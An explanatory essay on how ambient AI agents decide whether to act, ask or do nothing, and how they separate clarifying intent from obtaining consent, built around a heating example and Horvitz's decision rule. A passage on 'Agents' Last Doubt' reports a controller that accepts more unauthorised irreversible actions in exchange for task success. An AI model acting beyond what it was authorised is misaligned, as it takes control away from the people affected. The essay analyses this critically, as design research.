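# Clarifying intent and getting consent when an AI agent cannot hold a conversation

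## Agents that act where nobody is talking to them

An ambient agent is an AI system built into a home, vehicle or wearable device that senses its surroundings and can act without being addressed each time. A simple example is a thermostat that turns the heating down once the household seems to have gone to bed. Voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa and Google's Gemini were first designed to answer people who addressed them by name, and their makers have been adding ambient behaviour. The two kinds of system differ most when something is unclear, because an assistant that has just received a spoken request can reply with a question, while an ambient agent often has nobody to ask. The person may be asleep, driving or unaware that there is anything in the room to talk to.

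When nobody is talking to an agent, it still has to work out what the person wants and whether it has permission to do it. These questions are easy to confuse because someone who asks for a thing aloud usually answers both at once. Without a request, the agent may know what the person wants and still not know whether it is allowed to act.

### From answering to acting

*Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) defines proactivity as anticipatory behaviour that addresses a person's needs "without an explicit request", and distinguishes three levels of it. An agent that prepares gathers or organises material without presenting it or changing anything. One that suggests shows the person something to review, and one that executes acts without further confirmation. The paper's examples are mostly office and research work, but the levels fit a bedroom well enough, where an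 agent could work out a new heating schedule and keep it in reserve, show a small "warmer?" on the bedside clock, or turn up the boiler.

Consumer products for the home reached the third depth some years ago. *Enable Alexa to Proactively Act on Hunches Without Customers Needing to Ask* (Grossman, 2020) announced that Amazon's customers could let Alexa act by itself on "Hunches", its guesses about what a household would want done. *Control Your Home Temperature with Alexa Hunches* describes the heating version. The customer switches on a "sleep" or "away" temperature in the app, and from then on the system adjusts the thermostat whenever it estimates that people are asleep or out, without anyone saying anything at the time. Newer versions use more evidence. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing division, describes a platform called Omnisense that combines many sensors, so that Alexa+ (the current,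 more conversational Alexa) can start a morning routine when it recognises a particular person, or send an alert about an unlocked garage door.

In October, Amazon (2026) put the number of customers using the new Alexa in the hundreds of millions. That month it also launched a speaker with a built-in home camera and a cheaper one with a built-in hub for lights, locks and thermostats. In July, Amazon (2026) had told device makers that customers who move to Alexa+ set up twice as many Routines, its term for automated sequences. These are the company's own figures, and they measure uptake, not how often people were happy with the result.

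The closest vehicle example of an ambient agent is still partly a conversation. *Your car with Google built-in is about to get smarter* (Agnihotri, 2026) describes a driver who says "It's foggy and freezing in here", and Gemini responds by turning up the heat and switching on the defroster. The driver has complained but not explicitly requested anything. In the sample exchange on Google's product page, the assistant announces both changes as it makes them, without asking first. The case is borderline because the driver has already started the exchange by saying "Hey Google", tapping the screen or pressing a button on the steering wheel. *Google just showed off Gemini's next big leap for cars* (Sharma, 2026) reports on a demonstration in a Volvo EX60 where Gemini answered questions about the world outside, but it also had access to the front camera only after someone invoked the assistant.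 A car that detected a misted windscreen and ran the defroster unprompted would fully meet the definition.

The clearest example for wearables is the research prototype in *Sensible Agent* (Du and Lee, 2025), software for an augmented-reality headset that offers help before the wearer asks. An AI model analyses a frame from the headset's camera while a sound classifier estimates the noise level. The system uses both to infer what the wearer is probably doing and picks something to offer, such as a translation or a dish on a menu. It then chooses how to present the offer and which replies to accept. For example, it accepts a nod if the wearer's hands are busy and uses icons instead of speech if the place is loud. It completes the task only after the wearer accepts, which puts it at the "suggest" depth.

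Glasses on sale act less on their own. When pre-orders opened in November 2026 for the smart glasses that Google makes with Samsung, Gentle Monster and Warby Parker, the wearer started Gemini by saying "Hey Gemini" or tapping the frame, according to Schenck (2026), in *Google is officially entering its 'Hey Gemini' era*. Gangwar and AssembleDebug (2026), in *Google's next Gemini trick could change how you use Android XR glasses*, found evidence in the code of Google's app that Gemini might in future turn on the glasses' camera automatically to answer a question about the surroundings, probably with a setting to disable this, though the feature may not launch. Judging by these products, assistants in the home commonly act unprompted, while those in cars and glasses mostly still wait for a word or a tap.

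### Why there may be no conversation

According to Du and Lee, spoken commands can fail even for a willing user because they are awkward in company, taxing under time pressure, or impractical. A cook with full hands beside a loud extractor fan can't use a touchscreen or be heard over the noise. A driver can talk, but a question in the middle of a junction distracts them from the road. These are all forms of interruption cost, meaning the time, attention, safety or social ease a person loses when asked a question.

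Sleep and absence are harder, because the person cannot answer at the time. Alexa's automatic heating control operates when residents are asleep or away. An absent resident may answer a message on a phone, but perhaps an hour too late. A sleeping resident can answer in the morning, or immediately if the agent wakes them, but a question about the thermostat would not justify waking someone.

Some people do not know that the agent exists. In *Implicit Interactions in Proactive Systems*, Bisante, Dix and colleagues place sensor-based interactions on a spectrum of intention. At one end are deliberate gestures, such as flicking a tablet to turn a page. At the other are "incidental" interactions, in which people carry on with what they were doing and do not intend a system to use the data. The paper separates the sensed task, which the person would have done anyway, from the supported task, which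 the system carries out using what it has sensed. For example, if someone walks to the kitchen at 4 am for a glass of water, the house may treat the movement as the start of the day and turn on the lights. The walk is the sensed task and turning on the lights is the supported task, but the person did not intend the walk as a signal.

Knowing how a system works changes how people interact with it. People who learn that movement switches on the lights may start to move for that purpose, and their movements become more like commands. A resident of several months has probably learned this but a guest on the first evening has not, so the same movement is different evidence of what each of them wants.

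### A remark at eleven at night

The rest of this discussion uses one example. At 11 pm a resident mutters "it's freezing in here". A baby is asleep in the home, and a guest is working in the next room. The home's agent has a microphone and controls the heating and a motorised window. It can turn up the heating, close the window, ask aloud, or do nothing.

Every option has a drawback. Turning up the heat may also warm the baby's room and the guest's. Closing the window makes noise because it is motorized, and someone may have opened it on purpose. Asking a question aloud may wake the baby, and the guest will hear it through the wall. Doing nothing leaves the resident cold, if the complaint was about the cold.

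The resident's words are almost the same as the driver's in Google's car, where a direct response looks reasonable. But the driver first pressed a button on the steering wheel, which made it clear that the next sentence was for the machine. The home has no such button, and the muttering resident has given no equivalent signal. The heating also affects other people in the home, who have said nothing.

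Quite a lot is unclear in four words:

- Was it an instruction at all? The resident may have been talking to a partner, to someone on the phone or to nobody. Households are full of such speech. Gerut (2025), in *Amazon’s new Alexa aims to detangle household chaos*, tells how Panos Panay, who runs Amazon's devices business, comes home at ten at night and calls out to a family of six to ask who fed the dog.
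- Which action? Heating and window would both help, and so would a blanket, which the agent cannot fetch.
- Which object? "In here" might mean the bedroom or the whole flat. Google had to correct a fault of this type: Thurrott's *Google Home Updated with Multiple Gemini Enhancements* covers a change after which a command for one room no longer targeted every device.
- How much? One degree or four, for twenty minutes or until morning. The remark contains no number.
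- Who spoke? It may have been the guest, through an open door. The speaker's identity also fixes what some words refer to. Android Authority pointed out in May 2026 that a question about "the nanny" or "my wife's car" works only if the assistant has the right person and the right thing in view.
- Does the speaker have the authority? A guest, a visiting child and the person who pays the bill may all be cold, and they do not all have the same say over the heating.

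These uncertainties compound, so an interpretation can seem safe at every step and still have a substantial chance of being wrong overall. If the agent is 90 per cent sure on each of the first five points, and errors are independent, the chance that it is right on all five is 0.9^5, or about 59 per cent. This figure is only an illustration, because real errors are probably not independent. An agent that mistakes the speaker, for example, may well mistake the room too.

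The sixth point does not belong in that sum, because even certainty about what the speaker meant does not establish that the speaker was entitled to decide.

### Clarification and consent

Clarification is finding out which of several possible things a person wants. Consent is a person's permission for an action or for the use of data about them, which they may not have given even if they want the result.

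Clarification is easy to recognise when an agent can hold a conversation. In Google's *Gemini for Home*, a user asks for the ingredients of Pad Thai on a shopping list, and the assistant asks about dietary restrictions or portion sizes before it adds them. Consent is hardly an issue here, because the user asked for the list to change and only the details were undecided. With Alexa's automatic heating control, by contrast, the customer gave permission in the app, perhaps months ago, but it is still uncertain on a given night whether anybody is asleep.

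Suppose the agent guesses correctly that the resident at 11 pm would like to be warmer. That does not give it permission to turn up the heating. The resident may have agreed with a partner to keep the baby's room cool, may share the bill with someone who objects, or may prefer to put on a jumper. People can want something without authorising somebody else to do it for them; plenty would like a tidier desk but would be annoyed to find that a visitor had tidied it. Even if the resident has allowed the agent to control the heating at night, the agent still has to work out whether tonight's mutter was about the heating.

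A correct guess about what someone wants may be enough for a small favour such as holding a door open, because both people know the convention, the act happens in plain view, and the other person can decline. None of this is true of heating that rises during the night, which also warms people who never complained of the cold. Oh and colleagues argue that when nobody requested the work, an agent must judge whether, when and how to act, as well as do the work correctly. Permission can also differ between tasks for the same person and agent. In their example, a software developer lets an agent edit test code freely but insists on reviewing changes to the application itself.

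Amazon similarly has Alexa make suggestions by default but requires the customer's agreement before it acts automatically. According to Amazon's *Turn Hunches for Your Smart Home Devices On or Off*, Hunches are on by default, and customers who do not want the suggestions have to switch them off. Automatic actions need a separate set-up, and in Amazon's *Set Alexa to Take Action on Hunches* the customer can then choose among lights, plugs and switches, and groups of devices. One exception is the automatic sorting of devices into groups, which is on by default.

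Consent to the use of data is a separate difficulty, because the software has to process a muttered remark before it can classify it as an instruction or as talk. By the time the agent considers whether it may adjust the heating, it has already used a recording of someone's voice, possibly a guest's.

### Ways to proceed without talking

An agent in this position can still do several things, and they do not all bear on the same question.

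An agent that cannot ask what a person wants can still use context to make a better guess. A reading of 15 degrees, an open window and a voice that matches the resident's would make "please warm this room" a much more likely interpretation. But even a perfect guess about what the person wants would not settle whether the agent has permission to act.

The agent can ask less disruptively, with a dim line of text on the bedside clock or a single pulse on a watch. Neither will wake a baby, and the resident can reply with a tap or a nod. If the prompt names the action ("Bedroom to 19 degrees?"), one tap can confirm both intent and consent, but only for the resident, not for the guest or the baby.

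The agent can also treat silence as consent. For example, it can display a notice that the heating will go up in two minutes, then raise it unless someone objects. The advantage is that a person who agrees doesn't have to do anything. But this approach assumes that the person saw the notice, was free to object and knew how, and none of these is true of a resident who muttered and then fell asleep.

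Permission given in advance addresses consent. The household might have agreed in October that the agent may heat only the bedroom, to at most 20 degrees at night. The agent then doesn't need to ask permission again within those limits, but the agreement doesn't make it any clearer whether tonight's remark was a request for heat.

Finally, the agent can limit the harm its mistakes do. It might raise the temperature by one degree for twenty minutes and then let it fall back, which answers neither question but reduces the harm of a wrong answer to either. Not every action allows this. Bisante and colleagues cite automatic toll collection, where a driver who has passed the gate can neither undo the payment nor take another road. They also observe that people notice a light coming on, whereas air conditioning changes a room so gradually that they may not notice the system is running. Heating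 has the same problem, since a resident can easily reverse it in principle but must first notice the change. A resident who wakes at three in an overheated room has experienced an automation surprise, an event in which an automated system does something its user did not expect.

The agent can combine these measures. For example, it might infer that the resident is cold, stay within the October limits, warm only the bedroom by one degree and leave a message on the clock saying what it did. This may still be worse than asking a silent question or leaving the room as it is, depending on how likely the guess is to be right and how much harm each kind of error would do.

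## Choosing between acting, asking and doing nothing

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz worked out a rule for office software based on the chance that a guess is right and the harm each kind of error would do. In mixed-initiative interaction, either the person or the system may start an action or a question, so the system needs a way to decide when to start one. Horvitz's rule, taken from decision theory, is to calculate the expected value of each option for the user and choose the highest. The calculation is short, and it shows how much an agent loses when it cannot ask.

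### Horvitz's rule

The agent starts with evidence E, such as the text of an email, or a mutter and a thermometer reading. It then estimates p(G|E), the probability that the person has a particular goal G given that evidence. For the resident who muttered at 11 pm, G is to have the heating turned up. Below, p is short for p(G|E).

The agent also needs utilities, numbers between 0 and 1 for how good an outcome is for the person. Acting and waiting can each turn out well or badly depending on whether the person had the goal, which makes four outcomes, and the option of asking adds two more. An option's expected utility is the average of its two utilities, weighted by how likely each outcome is:

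EU(act) = p × u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) × u(act, unwanted)

The formulas for waiting and asking have the same form. On a graph with p along the bottom, each is a straight line that runs from the option's value when the person does not have the goal (p = 0) to its value when the person does (p = 1). The line for acting climbs steeply, because an unwanted action is bad and a wanted one is the best result available. The line for waiting usually falls. They cross at a probability that Horvitz calls p*. If acting and waiting are the only options, p* is the action threshold, the probability that an action is wanted above which acting is better than the alternatives. Setting the two formulas equal gives

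p* = a / (a + b)

where a is what the person loses if the agent acts needlessly, and b is what the person loses if it fails to act when it should have. When the two losses are equal the threshold is one half. When a needless action is nine times as bad as a missed one, it is 0.9.

The threshold for acting depends on the person's circumstances. In Horvitz's examples, it rises when someone is deep in another task, because an unwanted action is worse for them, and falls when someone is in a hurry, because a missed action is worse.

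The line for asking is typically flatter than the line for acting, because asking about something the person doesn't want is better than doing it, while asking about something they do want is worse than doing it. The asking line can therefore lie above the other two in the middle of the graph, which gives two thresholds. Doing nothing is best when p is below the lower threshold, asking is best between the two, and acting is best above the upper one. Once a designer has worked out the thresholds, the agent only has to compare p with them.

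### LookOut

Horvitz built the rule into LookOut, a meeting-scheduling assistant for Microsoft's Outlook email program. When a user opened a message, a text classifier estimated the probability that they wanted to look at the calendar or make an appointment. Horvitz's team had trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar.

Below the lower threshold, LookOut did nothing, though the user could still click its icon. Between the thresholds it asked the user, and in one mode an animated character asked aloud and listened for "sure" or "go away". If no answer came, the character made an apologetic gesture and vanished. Above the upper threshold, LookOut searched the message for a date and time, opened the calendar and filled in an appointment, which the user could correct and save. When it could not identify a day, it showed the whole week. Horvitz also fitted a model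 of how long to let people read before offering anything.

LookOut had two advantages over an agent in a home at night. Its user had just opened an email, so they were awake and looking at the screen when it asked a question. A wrong action also only opened an unwanted window, which the user could close. Horvitz reported timing data from several users but did not compare people's work with and without the rule, so LookOut is evidence that the rule can run in a real program, but not of how much it helps.

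### The heating example

The utilities below are invented for the resident at 11 pm. A question might cause little disturbance, such as a dim "warmer?" on the bedside clock when the resident is awake and can see it, or a lot, such as a question spoken aloud beside a sleeping baby.

| Option | Heating wanted | Heating not wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Turn up the heating | 1 | 0 |
| Wait | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Ask, if a question is cheap | 0.8 | 0.7 |
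| Ask, if a question is costly | 0.5 | 0.4 |

With a cheap question, the expected utilities are:

- acting: p
- waiting: 0.9 − 0.6p
- asking: 0.7 + 0.1p

Waiting and asking are equally good when p is 2/7, or about 0.29. Asking and acting are equally good when p is 7/9, or about 0.78. The agent should therefore wait when p is below 0.29, ask when it is between 0.29 and 0.78, and turn up the heating when it is above 0.78.

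The burdensome question lowers both utilities of asking by 0.3, so its line becomes 0.4 + 0.1p. Asking now beats waiting only if p is above 0.71, and beats acting only if p is below 0.44. No probability meets both conditions, so asking is never the best option. That leaves acting and waiting, which have equal expected utility at p = 0.9/1.6, or about 0.56. With these numbers, a reduction of about 0.19 is already enough to rule out asking.

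If the agent cannot ask, it must choose between acting and doing nothing when p is between 0.29 and 0.78, the range in which it would otherwise have asked. The loss is greatest at p = 0.56, where the highest expected utility it can achieve falls from about 0.76 to 0.56. At 0.1 or 0.9 nothing changes, because the agent would not have asked anyway. In the earlier illustration, the agent is 59 per cent sure of its reading of the mutter, so it would ask a question if doing so caused little disruption. If it cannot ask, it turns up the heating, because 0.59 is above the 0.56 threshold for acting, and it is wrong about four times in ten.

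This is the central difficulty for an agent with no conversation channel. The rule still picks the best remaining option, but that option can be poor, and improving it requires changing the inputs, not the calculation. *Reflections on Challenges and Promises of Mixed-Initiative Interaction* (Horvitz, 2007) mentions additional sensing, alongside dialogue, as a way to understand a situation better before acting. The extra evidence may move p out of the uncertain middle. A designer can also make questions less of a burden, or make actions easy to undo, which raises the utility of an unwanted action and so lowers the threshold for acting.

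Sometimes the agent can act without resolving its uncertainty. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) propose a test that uses no probabilities. The agent acts if some action is acceptable under every preference the person might have. If each possible preference could be met but no single action suits them all, it asks. If the request is impossible as it stands, it proposes the permitted change that compromises the request least. Suppose the agent is sure the resident wants heat but cannot tell whether "in here" meant the bedroom or the whole flat. If warming the bedroom is acceptable either way, the agent can do that without asking. But if the remark might have been idle talk, no amount of heating passes the test. The test's weakness is that one far-fetched possibility can block an action that is almost certainly welcome, so somebody has to decide which possibilities count.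 Li and colleagues tested language models on tasks such as scheduling meetings and choosing apartments, and found that a model could pick the right kind of step and still produce an unusable action or question.

### Need, acceptance and admissible actions

Horvitz's rule has one probability in it, and two designs from 2026 add to it in different ways. Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, separate the probability that a person needs help from the probability that the person would accept an offer of it. A programmer whose tests keep failing may need help and still not want it in the middle of a delicate edit. PRISM makes an offer only if the probability of acceptance reaches

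C_FA / (C_FA + p_need × C_FN)

where C_FA is the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of missing someone who needed help. If a miss is twice as costly as a false alarm, a person who very probably needs help (0.9) gets an offer when acceptance is at least 0.36 likely. For a person who probably doesn't (0.2), the bar is 0.71.

A fast model makes both estimates. If the estimate for acceptance is within a set margin of the decision threshold, PRISM runs a slower round of reasoning before deciding. With a margin of 0.1, it ran the slower round in about 11 per cent of cases.

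Fu and colleagues tested PRISM on 233 recorded clips of people coding, writing and going about daily life. A panel of three language models judged whether help was needed and likely to be accepted. About 23 per cent of PRISM's offers were false alarms, compared with 50 per cent for an earlier system trained for the same benchmark, and both caught nearly every case where help was wanted. The rate for DeepSeek-R1, the larger model used to train PRISM, was 28 per cent. When human experts did the judging, the rates were 26 per cent for PRISM and 30 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. Using slow reasoning selectively produced fewer false alarms than using it everywhere (21 per cent against 25), and added 20 milliseconds rather than 136 to the fast model's response time at the 95th percentile.

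The formula's derivation in the appendix inverts a fraction, so the bar rises with need instead of falling. With the values used above, a need of 0.9 would set the bar at 0.64 instead of 0.36, and the agent would be most reluctant to help the people who most needed it. According to a footnote, the reported results use this inverted version. The experiments therefore support the general design, with its two estimates and extra reasoning near the boundary, better than they support the formula in the main text.

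PRISM also chooses only between making an offer and staying silent. An offer is closer to asking than to acting in Horvitz's scheme, because the user can turn it down. In the bedroom example, PRISM could decide whether to show "warmer?" on the clock, but it has no rule for starting the boiler unasked.

*Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that can stay silent, ask, assist (with a suggestion or a draft, for example) or act. Before comparing these options, the agent rules out any it is not permitted to take. To do this, it keeps its beliefs about the situation, including what the person wants and how interruptible they are, separate from a permission ledger. The ledger lists the objects, purposes and actions that someone has authorised and when each authorisation expires. Any new evidence can change the agent's beliefs, but only a verified grant, change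 of scope or withdrawal can change the ledger. A person who accepts a suggestion, or behaves as if pleased with it, has not authorised anything further.

An action is admissible if the ledger permits it and the estimated probability of a severe loss is below a fixed limit. Silence always counts as permitted, and a question that requests permission can be admissible even when the action itself is not. The agent then takes the admissible option with the highest long-run value, staying silent unless another option has a higher value than silence.

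In this framework, the value of silence includes the chance to keep watching and step in later. Horvitz leaves that chance implicit in his single number for waiting. His thresholds are a special case of the framework, in which the agent makes one decision and only the probability of need varies. Tang and colleagues point out that outside that case, a fixed threshold on need may not give the best choice. For example, the same probability that the resident is cold could justify a good suggestion but not a clumsy one.

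Tang and colleagues' framework describes agents, but they did not build one. They rated 13 representative datasets and studies of proactive help, and 11 of these measured no outcome for human participants. One of the other two was an hour-long study of 12 people wearing smart glasses. The other covered a semester of classroom use by 1,508 students, but the researchers could not link sessions to individual students. None of the 13 followed the same people over a longer period, so there is little evidence on whether any of these decision rules improves daily life.

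### Who supplies the numbers

LookOut came with default utilities, which users could replace. They could also set the two thresholds directly, though Horvitz observed that anyone who does this is implicitly choosing utilities. Few residents would know what utility to enter for being cold at 11 pm, so most homes would run on the manufacturer's defaults. If the default for needless heating is 0.3 instead of 0, the probability at which acting becomes better than waiting drops from 0.56 to 0.46, and an agent that is 50 per cent sure turns the heating up instead of leaving it alone. A company that wants its product to seem helpful has a reason to prefer the higher score. The table also contains only the resident's utilities, although the heating affects the baby and the guest.

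A language model may not follow the numbers it is given. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) tested models on the same decision in three equivalent forms, as a probability threshold, as the relative severity of two errors, and as a bet. For example, "act above 33 per cent" is equivalent to "a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm". The strongest model plotted, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, came close to the stated threshold in every form. Weaker models drifted from it, and their thresholds changed with the wording; many required a higher probability before acting when the decision was described as a bet. The tests covered kidney disease screening, a deception game and social science experiments, so we can only guess how a small model in a thermostat would behave. Still, the result is a reason to compare the probability with the threshold in ordinary code rather than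 in a prompt.

An agent that follows its decision rule exactly can still choose badly if its probabilities are wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) describes an experiment in which models decided whether to accept contracts, and all of them quite consistently applied a threshold to their own estimated chance of success. Suppose the heating agent reports 0.85 in situations where the resident wants heat only 60 per cent of the time. If a question would burden the resident only slightly, the agent should ask, for an expected utility of 0.76, but it acts and gets 0.60. The error does no harm when the reported and true probabilities fall on the same side of every threshold, so a designer needs accurate probabilities mainly near the thresholds.

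Fu and colleagues found that inaccurate probability estimates can harm a refined decision rule more than a crude one. They compared a fixed threshold of 0.5 with PRISM's threshold, which varies with need, using a base model whose estimates had not been calibrated (adjusted to match real frequencies). The fixed threshold produced fewer false alarms, 28 per cent against 32, and missed far fewer people who wanted help. PRISM's threshold also depends on a second estimate, which adds another source of error.

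Rare, severe harms make the threshold for acting hard to set because small differences in their probability can change it substantially. Suppose that turning up the heating carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of dangerously overheating the baby's room, and that the parents would score this at −200, on a scale where ordinary outcomes lie between 0 and 1. The expected loss is 0.2, which raises the threshold from 0.56 to 0.69. If the chance is one in ten thousand, the threshold is 0.58. If it is one in 200, the agent should never act. An agent that acts once a night would have to count accidents over several years to tell these cases apart.

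Tang and colleagues' limit on the probability of severe loss is meant for such cases, because it applies no matter how large the benefit is. But the agent checks the limit against its own beliefs, so an agent that underestimates the danger can exceed the limit without knowing it. A fixed ceiling on the temperature of the baby's room would not depend on the agent's estimate of the danger.

### Permission as a limit on the choices

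Horvitz's formula has no term for permission. G is a goal, and p(G|E) measures how likely the person is to have it. One could hope that a high enough probability makes permission unnecessary, on the theory that people rarely object to getting what they want.

In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people which personal data an AI assistant could share with which tools. They then trained a system to predict each person's answers from their earlier ones and from the answers of similar people. They wanted to spare people from approving each of the many pieces of data an agent may need for a single task. The predictions were right 85.1 per cent of the time. But the system wrongly predicted permission for 15.2 per cent of the requests that people had refused, or roughly 350 of 2,319.

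Restricting the system to its most confident predictions raised accuracy to 94.4 per cent, but these covered only about a quarter of requests, and people had to decide the rest. The test was also easy in one respect, because Wu and colleagues counted only answers of "always share" and "never share" and dropped the less settled ones. A wrong guess about heating may matter less than one about data sharing. But the system predicted permission itself, using a record of each person's past decisions, and a guess that someone feels cold is weaker evidence of permission than such a prediction.

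Even p = 1 would not settle whether the agent has permission. Adding a penalty for acting without permission does not fully solve this, because an agent that is confident enough of a large enough benefit will still act without asking. In the heating example with no question available, a penalty of 0.3 for unauthorised heating raises the threshold from 0.56 to 0.75, but above 0.75 the agent still turns on the heating. On an ordinary night, a penalty above 0.7 would stop it at every probability. On a night so cold that waiting scores 0 when heat is wanted, the penalty would have to exceed 1.

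*Agents' Last Doubt* (Liu, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a controller that uses a penalty of this kind. At each step, the controller chooses among asking the user, looking something up, making a reversible change and making an irreversible one. It scores each option by taking the chance of completing the task and subtracting the burden of the interaction and the chance of an unauthorised irreversible action, with all three weighted equally. If two options have the same interaction burden, the controller therefore prefers one that is ten percentage points more likely to complete the task, even if it is five points more likely to result in an unauthorised irreversible action.

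In simulated tasks, the controller raised the benchmark score of the agent it steered by 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the rate of unauthorised and other critical errors also rose by 0.022. The controller chose to ask in only 0.36 per cent of its decisions on that benchmark. Liu and colleagues state that the result is about competence, not safety. The experiment shows that an agent can score better overall while making critical errors more often. It doesn't show that the penalty caused the extra errors, because Liu and colleagues did not compare the penalty with an outright ban.

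The reply to this problem is to let consent limit which actions are available, rather than counting it as one more utility. The agent first removes whatever it has no permission to do, then compares the expected values of the remaining actions. Tang and colleagues' ledger has this structure, and *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes a practical version, in which fixed code guards certain actions while the rest of the agent's reasoning stays flexible. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) reports a small trial of one such guard, ConLeash. Participants typed a limit in ordinary language, such as never sending a particular tax form to anyone, and ConLeash enforced it while a live agent worked on their task. Of 16 participants, 15 preferred ConLeash to the baseline system and one had no preference. These preferences, based on a few tasks, don't show how many unwanted actions ConLeash would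 stop in a year.

For the resident at 11 pm, the order of the steps changes the outcome. If the household has never authorised heating at night, the agent drops that option even at p = 0.99. It can wait or, if a silent display is available, show a request for permission. If the household has authorised heating the bedroom up to 20 degrees, the agent runs Horvitz's comparison on actions within that limit.

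Treating consent as a strict limit can stop an agent from preventing serious damage, for instance when the pipes are about to freeze and nobody is home to approve the heating. The usual solution is to authorise emergency actions beforehand, but this only covers emergencies that somebody anticipated. The limit also depends on the quality of the agreement behind it. *The Axiom of Consent* (2026) points out that a recorded authorisation does not by itself show that the person was informed, was free to refuse or could withdraw, and that consent in one domain does not carry over to another. For example, the system would also record an authorisation from a resident who tapped "allow" only to get through the set-up screens.

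Even when a permission has a limit, the agent may still have to rely on probability. It can check a 20-degree limit with a thermometer, but if the permission covers only requests from the resident, it also has to judge whose voice it heard. If it mistakes the guest for the resident, it will wrongly conclude that the request is permitted and turn up the heating.

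## Working out what a person means from context

Horvitz's rule and its successors take p, the probability that the person wants the action, as an input. To estimate p, an agent has to collect readings, list what the person might mean, score each possibility, and judge whether the scores are good enough to act on. An early mistake often goes undetected in later steps. For example, if the agent leaves "close the window" off its list of possible meanings, scoring the others carefully won't add it.

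### What the sensors supply

When the resident muttered "it's freezing in here" at 11 pm, the home recorded the sound, the temperature and the position of the window. Oh and colleagues recommend that agents keep observed facts apart from states they have only inferred. Here, "15 degrees" is an observation, while "the resident is cold" and "the resident was talking to the house" are inferences, which the agent should be readier to drop when new evidence arrives.

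Cameras and directional microphones add evidence that a person's words leave out. *OmniSmartHome* (Jung, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI models use this evidence, with 1,360 simulated scenes and 272 recorded in real rooms. In each scene, a person makes a spoken request, and the model has to work out which device they mean from the picture, the sound and information about the household. The table gives the percentage of devices identified correctly by Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, and by people.

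| How the speaker indicates the device | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|
| Naming it | 95.3 | 97.8 |
| Its sound ("that humming noise") | 97.6 | 93.1 |
| Its direction ("on my right") | 87.5 | 93.4 |
| Pointing ("turn that off") | 76.4 | 97.3 |
| Who is speaking ("my room") | 72.4 | 91.7 |

Jung and colleagues looked at the errors of four other models. When the speaker pointed, about half of the wrong choices were the device nearest the speaker's hand or body. When the speaker faced the camera, three of the four models confused the speaker's left and right more than 70 per cent of the time. When the speaker said "my room", the models often failed to look up who was speaking, and some then picked a device in the room where the speaker was standing.

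Every scene in the test contains a real request, so the scores don't measure whether a model can tell a request from a grumble. That was the first uncertainty about the mutter, and a better camera might not resolve it.

### Listing what the person might mean

A language model can suggest meanings for a vague remark even if no programmer anticipated the remark. In *Sasha*, King, Yu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a description of a simulated home and requests that stated a goal but no action, such as "make it cozy in here". Twenty people rated its plans, about 47 per cent of which were consistently popular. One of these plans, for "help me wind down", dimmed and warmed the lights, lowered the speaker's volume and turned off the television. Another 40 per cent of the plans divided the raters. For example, in a home where it could control only lights, GPT-4 responded to "let the guest in" by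 turning on the hall light. One rater found this useful, but another thought GPT-4 should have refused.

The raters were harshest when the home had no suitable device and GPT-4 used an unsuitable one anyway. In one case, it planned to tell a smart speaker to stop cleaning. GPT-4 made this kind of error on 16 per cent of commands. King and colleagues cut that by 15 percentage points by first asking the model separately whether any device in the home could serve the goal, but it then wrongly refused 4 per cent more commands. When Sasha finds no suitable device, it asks the user to explain, which doesn't work if the user has fallen asleep.

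*HomeBench*, by Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), tests how models handle requests that a home cannot fulfil. They generated more than 170,000 instructions for 100 simulated homes, many for devices or functions the home lacked, and tested 13 models. GPT-4o correctly refused 79 per cent of single impossible instructions. When a message contained several instructions, all impossible, its success rate was 0.0 per cent. Success required getting every part right, and GPT-4o caught many of the impossible parts but never all of them, scoring 55 on a measure that gives partial credit. Adding four worked examples to the prompt raised its success rate to 62 per cent, although this category had only 97 test messages.

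Newer models do better, especially if they can check the state of the home. *SMH-Bench* (2026) includes 150 ambiguous requests, such as a complaint that the dining room "feels like a steamer". Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled 61.3 per cent of them when it had only a written summary of the home, and 91.3 per cent when it could query rooms and devices itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score, 92.0 per cent. The benchmark counts a well-judged question to the user as a success, so the models would probably score lower if they could not ask. They were also less reliable in homes with more devices, because there were more candidates to choose from.

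Ordinary code can do part of the checking. In the system that Jin, Ni and colleagues (2026) describe in *Proactive Rejection and Grounded Execution*, a language model compares the request with the current state of the home. Fixed rules then confirm that the room exists, that it contains the device, and that the device has the function. The system rejected 87 per cent of invalid instructions from HomeBench. On a second benchmark of only 50 tasks, it raised the share solved without an unnecessary question from 43 to 71 per cent, a gain of at most 14 tasks.

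An agent can tell from an inventory of devices that a request is impossible, but not which of several possible actions the person prefers. *AdaHome* (2026), a home assistant that runs on small local models, succeeded on 26 of 30 direct commands (86.7 per cent). Its ambiguous commands had no single right answer to compare with, because several plans could be valid depending on the user's preferences.

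Past conversations can help an agent narrow down what a person means. According to *PEC-Home* (2026), people's commands get shorter over long use, as they leave out the room, the device, the operation or the setting. A resident who said "turn the bedroom heating up to 19" in October might say only "bit cold" in January. An agent with a record of the October command can reasonably guess the missing parts, but it has no such history for a guest who says the same thing.

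### Giving each meaning a probability

*Trail* (Masood, Vasisht and Gupta, 2026) describes a home controller that runs entirely on local hardware and produces a probability for each interpretation. It uses a small model that scores a fixed list of choices instead of writing free text. The model first chooses a room, then a device in that room, then an operation on that device. The controller multiplies the three probabilities and does not act if their product is below a set threshold.

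Suppose the model assigns probabilities of 0.9 to the bedroom, 0.7 to the thermostat rather than the window motor, and 0.95 to raising the temperature. Their product is about 0.60. The earlier estimate of 59 per cent for the mutter assumed that errors were independent. Trail doesn't need that assumption, because each probability already takes the previous choices into account, but the accuracy of the product still depends on the accuracy of the three probabilities.

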